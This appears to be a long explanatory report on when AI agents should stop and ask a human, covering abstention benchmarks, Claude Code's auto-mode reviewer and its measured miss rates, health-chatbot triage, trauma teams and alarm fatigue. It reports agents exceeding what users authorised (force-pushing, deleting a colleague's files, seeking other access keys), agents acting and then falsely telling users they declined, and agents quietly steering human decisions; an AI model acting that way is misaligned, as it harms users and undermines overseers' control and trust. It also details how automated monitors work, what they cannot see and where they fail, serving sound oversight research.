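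Every task in *HiL-Bench* has gaps, so the test can't show how often an agent stops when it has everything it needs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing tasks. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

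Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of the 263 pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. These combined scores don't show that Gemini was more likely to act when it shouldn't. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases where it should act and stopped correctly in 65.4% of those where it should stop, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude.

Across all the models, the agent properly refused or asked a question in 59.9% of the runs where it needed to stop. In another 17.8%, it held back, which does no direct damage, but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, it went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, it acted and then told the user that it had declined, so the user would have had no reason to check.

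Models refused about equally often whether a task would change something (63.0%) or not (62.0%), although a wrong action usually does more harm than a wrong report. When the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had seen it and carried on in 74% of the failures. Better information alone would not have prevented those failures, but a mandatory trigger on the action itself might have.

The companies behind the models in these two tests have since released newer ones, which may score differently.

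### Questions in everyday use

Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent stops at the right moments, because complex tasks tend to have more steps. An agent that asked questions at random, about once every hundred steps, would also ask more often on complex tasks.

Users' reasons for interrupting may be more informative. According to Anthropic, users supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In at least some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked. An operator could review a sample and count how often the agent could have known that something was missing.

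The format of questions also affects how many are worth asking. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the company built a question tool for Claude Code because answering questions in plain text took users too long. If a question takes half as long to answer, the cost ratio doubles, so the agent should ask even when an error is less likely.

### Training agents to ask

Better general ability doesn't reliably make agents better at stopping. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies. Claude improved at stopping by 13 points and Gemini by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. Among the 17 models, a model that solved the first version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the second.

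*HiL-Bench* provides evidence that direct training can help. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and receives a score for its behaviour. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, it asked about more of the gaps, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

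Unlike the fine-tuned model in *Act or Escalate?*, this one had to detect for itself that something was missing. The transfer between types of task suggests it learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. But every training task contained gaps, and the simulated human was always available, so the results don't show how the model would behave when most tasks need no questions.

The reward also contains an implicit threshold for asking. Leaving aside the final reward, a question increases the reward on average whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, because at 25% the expected gain (0.25 × 0.3) equals the expected penalty (0.75 × 0.1). A team with little time for questions would want a larger penalty. Anyone who trains an agent this way should choose these numbers as deliberately as they would an explicit threshold.

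### How chatbots triage patients

Consumer health chatbots make a similar decision when they advise someone whether to go to an emergency department or wait. Independent researchers have tested them on written cases, so their miss rates are better documented than those of most agents.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service missed 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses came from four case descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma case, the chatbot identified a warning sign in the patient's blood results but then gave reasons to discount it. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses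 to cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It recommended too much care in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four emergency descriptions to six general-purpose models and found that the miss rate depended heavily on the form of the answer. The models missed 17% with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed a free answer, but was 21% when the same rewritten cases required a one-letter answer.

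Many of the free answers were conditional, for example telling the patient to check their blood sugar and go to an emergency department if it was high. The scoring counted such advice as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and therefore as a miss. A patient could check and report back, which a test with only one message can't measure, so these answers may be safer than the 50% suggests.

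Weilnhammer and colleagues found a much lower rate for psychiatric emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, with 50 high-risk responses from each.

| Cases | System | Emergencies or high-risk cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis, 16 variants of each description | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% |
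| Asthma and ketoacidosis, original prompt | Six general-purpose models | 16.7% |
| The same cases in a patient's words, free answer | Six general-purpose models | 50.0% |
| The same cases in a patient's words, one-letter answer | Six general-purpose models | 20.8% |
| High-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| High-risk breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| High-risk breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 22% |
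| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots | 5.5% |

The psychiatric chatbots missed few emergencies partly because they overstated urgency. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. They ranked the cases in a similar order but used different cutoffs between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy improved and missed emergencies did not increase. An operator may likewise be able to fix an agent that asks too often by moving its threshold, without retraining it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) points out that triage systems built on language models generally don't specify how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, so users can't tell what trade-off they are getting.

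Chatbots may not ask questions even when a longer conversation gives them the chance. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), even weak agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but the strongest models passed only 76% to 88% of the checks on triage quality. They failed mainly because they recommended a level of care before asking enough questions.

Users can also talk a chatbot out of a correct decision. *SIM-UT* (2026) simulated patients who played down their symptoms. Chatbots that had correctly recognised an emergency, such as bleeding in pregnancy, backed down after remarks like "it's basically stopped", sometimes when the patient had given no new medical information. An agent may similarly give way when a user replies "it's fine, go ahead" to a warning about a shared server. A hard trigger avoids this for the most serious actions.

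*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp service on which nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month. A language model picks out symptoms and background details from each message, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote. Fixed rules, not the model, then determine whether the case is an emergency. The system has triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7% of them. Its over-escalation rate is 17.8%, and missed emergencies have not increased. Nurses can mark both kinds of error as they answer, so they can also catch emergencies that the system did not flag.

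## Having a second model check before a human is asked

An agent that misjudges its own work needs an outside check, but sending every doubtful action to a person soon exhausts their attention. An operator can have a second model check these actions first. Hospitals began doing something similar in the 1990s. According to *Trauma team activation varies across Dutch emergency departments*, concern about over-triage and rising costs led some of them to add a smaller trauma team alongside the full one.

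### Two trauma teams instead of one

Stavanger University Hospital in Norway introduced a second, smaller trauma team in 2009 and dropped it in 2018, so its records show the effect of both changes. Before 2009, staff called either the full team of 13 or nobody. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* (Rehn, Lossius and colleagues, 2012) describes the new system. Staff still called the full team for a strong warning sign, such as low blood pressure or a suspected spinal injury. For a single weaker sign, such as being over 60 or having been in a car whose airbag went off, they called two surgeons and two nurses. For two weaker signs, they called the full team. The smaller team could also call in the rest if the patient turned out to be unstable.

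| | One team, 2004–2008 | Two teams, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patients who met no team | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| Share of alerts that were needless | 61.5% | 71.6% |
| Staff hours per needless alert | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Staff hours on needless alerts per severely injured patient | 7.4 | 7.1 |

With a single team, responding to weaker signs meant summoning 13 people more often. A needless call to the smaller team took an estimated 2 staff hours, compared with 6.5 for the team of 13. The hospital could therefore accept more needless alerts, and it missed fewer severe injuries.

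Some of the improvement may have come from the written criteria and training introduced with the second team. But the gain disappeared when a national plan returned the hospital to one team. In *Changing from a two-tiered to a one-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, Thorsen, Narvestad and colleagues (2021) report that the miss rate rose from 15% to 30%, while the share of needless alerts stayed at about 84%. They suggest that crews hesitated to summon the full team for patients who would previously have met the smaller one, many of them old people who had fallen. The national plan also changed the criteria, so the change in teams may not explain all of the rise.

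The smaller team also creates a risk. In 2009 and 2010 it met 40 of the 183 severely injured patients, who depended on four people noticing how badly hurt they were. Counting only the full team as escalation raises the miss rate from 19.1% to 41%. *The role of emergency medicine physicians in trauma care in North America* notes that there is little detailed evidence on how patients met by the smaller team fare.

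The four people at least examined the patient, which gave them information that the ambulance crew's report lacked. A second check on an AI agent often involves no new information.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode puts an automated reviewer between the agent and the user. Anthropic explained the design in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a later version. An action goes through up to six steps:

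1. The software applies the user's own permission rules and allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Some protected files, including the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the automated reviewer. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
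4. If the filter flags the action, the reviewer goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the reviewer still wants to block the action, the agent receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer path.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user. An approved action resets the first count but not the second.

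Most actions pass the filter, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't. After a needless block, the agent usually just has to retry once and doesn't interrupt anyone.

In the last step, Claude Code turns to the user because of the number of blocked actions, whereas the smaller trauma team calls for help because of the patient's condition. A single blocked attempt to delete a production database triggers a notification, which the user can follow up, but it doesn't pause the agent. When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March, such a run ended when it reached the limit. In the later version, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. An operator who wants a person to decide on the most serious actions still needs mandatory triggers.

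### What the automated reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve a bad action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the reviewer's input made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. The reviewer had the fewest misses when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

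Because of this restriction, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't determine whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs or from a guess. Anthropic has since filled some gaps like this with facts that the software collects independently of the agent. For example, the software checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and checks whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine. If the reviewer can't determine what a sweeping delete command would remove, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact location or the user names it.

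### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together. In the table, a miss is a dangerous action that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a safe action that it blocks.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

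The reviewer blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The reasoning stage can therefore clear a false alarm, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter has passed. The published rates imply that, among the actions the filter flagged, the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the safe ones and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

The value of this trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the reasoning stage then prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action is at least roughly 800 times as bad as a needless block. In most coding work a miss is probably not that bad, since someone can usually undo the mistake. A miss may well be that bad when the action is irreversible and affects shared systems, so an operator who builds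 a similar reviewer could skip the reasoning stage for those actions and block whatever the filter flags.

The 17% comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which an automated reviewer may also be more likely to miss.

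Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. Few people seem to read that carefully. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### Mistaking a related approval for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The request was related to that action but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one.

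Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, so the weakness is hard to fix by adjusting a threshold. A stricter reviewer would block more of these actions, but also many that the user had requested. Where a mistake would be serious, an ask rule is safer because it requires a fresh approval each time.

### Comparing flagged sessions

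Anthropic published evidence from real use in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many users. Its safety systems had flagged some sessions from May and June for review, and a model graded each flagged session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

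These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. That would reverse the result, with auto mode having the higher rate. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions behind each percentage.

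Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The sample includes only accounts that agreed to share their data. The comparison is consistent with the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

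Another objection is that Anthropic is evaluating a product it sells, using cases it chose and flags from its own systems. Publishing the 17% miss rate counts somewhat in its favour, since a company that wanted only good publicity could have left it out.

Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, to test the reviewer with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the reviewer to known attacks.

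A second firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode.

### A test with ambiguous permissions

The first independent evaluation gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old software-generated files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests deliberately left open which targets the agent could touch or how risky the work was. The test, AmPermBench, produced 253 actions that changed something. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the study's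 counts.

| | Exceeded the user's permission | Within the user's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of those that didn't. It blocked about a fifth of each group, so a block didn't indicate whether the user had permitted the action.

The automated reviewer never received 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits inside the project folder. The counts imply that these edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. On the other 160 actions, the reviewer had a miss rate of 70.3% and a false-alarm rate of 31.9%.

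The reviewer did respond to how dangerous the work looked. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the researchers made the setting riskier, and it had a lower miss rate on requests that covered many targets than on those that covered one. Both results suggest it was better at judging whether an action was dangerous than whether it was permitted, as Anthropic had found in its own misses.

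The 17% and the 81% can both be right. Anthropic's rate covers only actions that the reviewer examined, so the fairer comparison is with 70.3%. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which somebody had recognised the problem, while every AmPermBench request leaves out something important. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to different workloads and don't consider the two results contradictory. An operator whose users give vague instructions about shared systems should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

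### Automated reviewers from other companies

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer in Codex, and Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the one Cursor built for its code editor. In all three products, a denial goes back to the agent first.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees tool results | No | Yes | Can open files itself |
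| When the user gets involved | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, or if the agent asks | After 3 denials in a row or 10 of the last 50, or if the agent asks | In about 7% of chats |
| Published miss rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | None |
| Blocks | 0.4% of safe actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |

The table doesn't show which reviewer is best, because each company tested on its own cases. Synthetic dangers may also be easier to recognise than real ones, as Anthropic's results suggest.

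Cursor's developers also ran the same case through the reviewer several times. When the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the reviewer's instructions were usually unclear. Any operator can copy this check, because it doesn't require people to agree on the right answer.

### When the missing information is in the user's head

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on another coding agent, Qwen Code. Of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, the reviewers approved 54% on Claude Code, 93% on Codex and 80% on Qwen Code.

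The researchers looked for the reason and found that in 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

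A human reviewer other than the user could not have known the rule either. AmPermBench therefore partly measures whether reviewers can guess unstated limits, so its miss rates make their judgement look worse than it is. Breaking those limits would still have caused real harm. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes that the answer key forbade. A reviewer that noticed the request didn't make clear whether an action was allowed could have blocked it until the user decided.

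Yang and colleagues next added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could touch, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-alarm rate, original request | False-alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

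Moving a threshold normally reduces one type of error but increases the other. Here both fell because the reviewers had new information. Claude Code's percentages are based on only 24 actions that went too far, and its reviewer's results varied between runs. With the original requests, the reviewer missed 13 of the 24 the first time, then 10 and 16 in two repeats.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. In a separate test, Claude Code with the stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

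*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar problem in code review. Ten models judged code written by other models, some of which was based on wrong assumptions. The lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. None distinguished correct code from wrong code well enough to serve as the check.

Tool results helped the checking model only when the limits were clear. In a common test across several models, adding tool results to the original requests left the miss rate about the same (58% without, 62% with). With the limits stated, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The reduction was largest when an agent cancelled jobs by number, because the command doesn't show who owns the job. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore measurably increases misses when the limits are stated, and an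 operator has to weigh that against the protection from hostile text.

Stating clear limits doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will block actions that exceed them. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. After the researchers stated the limits, it rated 30 medium-risk actions low on authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. An operator can prevent this with a rule that low risk never makes up for missing permission.

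The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside those limits. The share of tasks that ended exactly as intended rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, because it often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

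Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the answer key, so these results show what is possible when someone states the limits perfectly. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong, but the researchers didn't test incomplete statements or measure how often an agent would have to ask for clarification.

An operator can avoid repeated questions about limits that rarely change by writing them in the project's standing instructions. For example, the operator could write that agents may delete only branches their own user created. In Claude Code, both the agent and the automated reviewer would then have this rule when someone asks to "clean up old branches". A limit that the user mentions only in conversation is less dependable, because the software may drop that message when it shortens a long session.

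## How well people judge the requests they receive

Sending a case to a person protects nobody if they approve it without noticing the danger. The threshold formula therefore includes the reviewer's catch rate. The 13.6% used there comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

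The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
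| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Requiring both to approve would have blocked only 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. At those rates, if an error is 20 times as bad as asking a question, asking early in a session is better than acting only when the chance of error exceeds 29%. After 50 or more prompts, asking is never better.

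The testers in this experiment weren't working on their own code, so they may have read less carefully than developers whose own projects were at risk. They also lacked the main advantage that real users have over an automated reviewer, which is knowing what they meant the agent to do. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have made the task easier.

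Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so it's unclear whether a seventh of the testers would catch nearly everything or every tester would catch about one command in seven. An operator would want to know which, because in the first case it could choose better reviewers. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

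Anthropic also ran this experiment on a product it sells, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The 89% for auto mode depends on which commands Anthropic chose, and the reviewer did far worse on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench. The human result is harder to dismiss, because even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss more than half.

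### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of the permission prompts they see, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

Most commands are safe, so the 3% rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a hundred needed stopping, a perfect reviewer would reject 1%. Users can also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. But it does show that people readily reject some kinds of requests from the same product.

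The size of the request probably explains part of the difference. Users can see what is at stake in a plan to "delete 14 old branches from the shared server", but have to piece it together when they are shown one command at a time. Approving a plan also involves the kind of decision that people tend to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

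Timing probably matters too. Users see a plan while they are thinking about the task and before anyone has invested work in it, whereas a permission prompt appears during the task, often when they have turned to something else. Hospital staff describe the same problem in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. They quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they opened it for another reason.

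Some developers already put much of their effort into the early stages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes them setting limits in advance and planning with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result.

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A plan also can't cover what nobody foresaw, such as the login error that led one agent to search for other access keys. An operator could ask for approval of the plan and keep mandatory triggers for serious actions the plan didn't name. If the user approved archiving the branches, the agent should ask again before deleting them.

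### When the agent still makes the decision

Agents often ask people to choose between approaches rather than to approve a dangerous command. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much of such a choice the person really makes.

They had 50 professional analysts spend about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes, they faced four choices on the way:

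- measuring crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- comparing farms by their adjusted levels or by their changes over time
- assessing all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weighting farms by production or counting each one equally

Both options were defensible in every decision. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

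Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen if the agent favoured it. Unless some analysts chose options because the agent opposed them, the coin flip that picked the agent's option determined the outcome of 72% of these decisions.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had been assigned its position, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

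The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. Yet the positions it took on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that when humans are asked for approval only at the end, the agent may already have settled the choices that determine the answer.

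Escalation can therefore leave the decision with the agent even when a person formally makes it. The agent chooses when to ask, which options and facts to include, and which option to argue for. In 77% of decisions in the trial, the agent stated its view before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A log would record a human decision each time, and the two-by-two table would count every decision that needed a human as a correct escalation.

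Neither option was wrong in these cases, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. An analyst with no strong view has little reason to resist a sensible argument. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and its agents had instructions to argue for one side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

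Agents also lean towards particular options without being instructed to. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned position chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use that agent, their separate analyses may all rest on the same choices, and a reviewer checking any one analysis for errors would find nothing wrong.

Experience may not protect people from this. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices influenced experienced estate agents' valuations of homes as much as they influenced students' valuations. The students admitted the influence, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement.

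### Alarms that nurses learn to ignore

Hospitals have studied repeated requests for attention for much longer. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports that over 90% of alarms in children's intensive care, and over 70% in adult intensive care, are irrelevant to the patient's safety. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. People who receive so many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

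Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, measured how quickly nurses in a children's hospital responded to alarms. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 38 nurses received 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video, 50 of which needed action. That is about one alarm every three minutes, and about one that needed action every 11 hours. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

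According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the nurses still responded to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, so they had apparently learned which alarms to take seriously. A user of a coding agent can't easily do the same if a request to delete a database appears in the same box as a request to list some files. An operator could make requests from the most serious triggers look different, but this will work only if those requests remain rare.

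Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. At that rate, responses would take about three times as long after eight hours. The study was observational, so something else about the later hours of a shift may explain part of the increase.

Alarm fatigue also leads people to turn alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some, staff disabled or avoided the alarms. Similarly, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Even a high catch rate among the remaining prompts would not account for the commands that no longer produce one.

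### Why doctors override drug alerts

Electronic health records warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations and remind them of vaccinations and tests. In earlier studies, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations: that clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters, and that any alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

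The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, and about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts, over three and a half years. The results were clearest for reminders.

| Change | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient | 10% lower |
| More patients or visits in a year | No detectable effect |
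| More months since a new reminder first appeared | No steady decline |

The results fit the first explanation better than the second. If the effect of each extra reminder compounded, three more per visit would cut acceptance by about two thirds. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

The results of other studies conflict. In one that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, apparently because people got used to the alerts. A systematic review found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure, because doctors often have good reasons to override an alert.

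Probably the most useful finding for operators is that more than a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received were repeats for the same patient within the same year. An agent that asks the same question about each of 14 branches creates the same problem, and would avoid it by asking once about all 14.

### Looking for something that is rarely there

Removing needless requests may not be enough to ensure that people judge the rest well. People who search for weapons in luggage or tumours on scans tend to miss a target more often when targets are rare. After a long run of images without a target, they stop each search sooner and more readily conclude that nothing is there. Attention also tends to decline when people watch for infrequent signals for a long time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

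As agents improve, dangerous requests will become rarer, so people may get worse at spotting them. Anthropic's experiment can't separate this effect from tiredness or from the habit of clicking "approve", because every tester saw just one dangerous command among safe ones. Giving some testers several dangerous commands would help separate these effects.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer answers 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one will come up about once every 20 working days. Planting one a day would raise the share of dangerous requests, real or planted, from 0.1% to about 2%, and would show whether the reviewer was still paying attention. Reviewers who miss a planted request could take a break, move to other work or get more training. Planted commands must be unable to run, as in Anthropic's experiment.

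Reviewers should know that such tests happen, even if they don't know when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear a bad score may start refusing anything unusual, which would raise the catch rate but also lead to many needless refusals.

### Requests with a fixed structure

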